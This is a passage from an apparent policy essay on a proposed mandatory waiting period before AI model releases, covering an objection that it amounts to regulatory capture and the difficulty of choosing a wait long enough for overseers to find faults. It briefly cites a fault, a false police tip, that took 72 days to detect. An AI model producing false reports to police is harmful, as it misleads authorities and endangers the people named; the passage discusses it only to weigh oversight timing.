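A delay at one company also does not slow its competitors, which is a reason to require the longer wait by law. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had objected to this proposal and called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He meant that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. A wait could allow more time for review even if it protected the leading companies.

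A more practical difficulty is choosing the length of the wait. A wait helps only if overseers can find and fix serious problems before it ends, and there is little public evidence on how long that takes. A fault that took 72 days to find, as the false police tip did, would come to light after a 14-day or 60-day wait had ended. A 90-day wait would leave 18 days to fix it.
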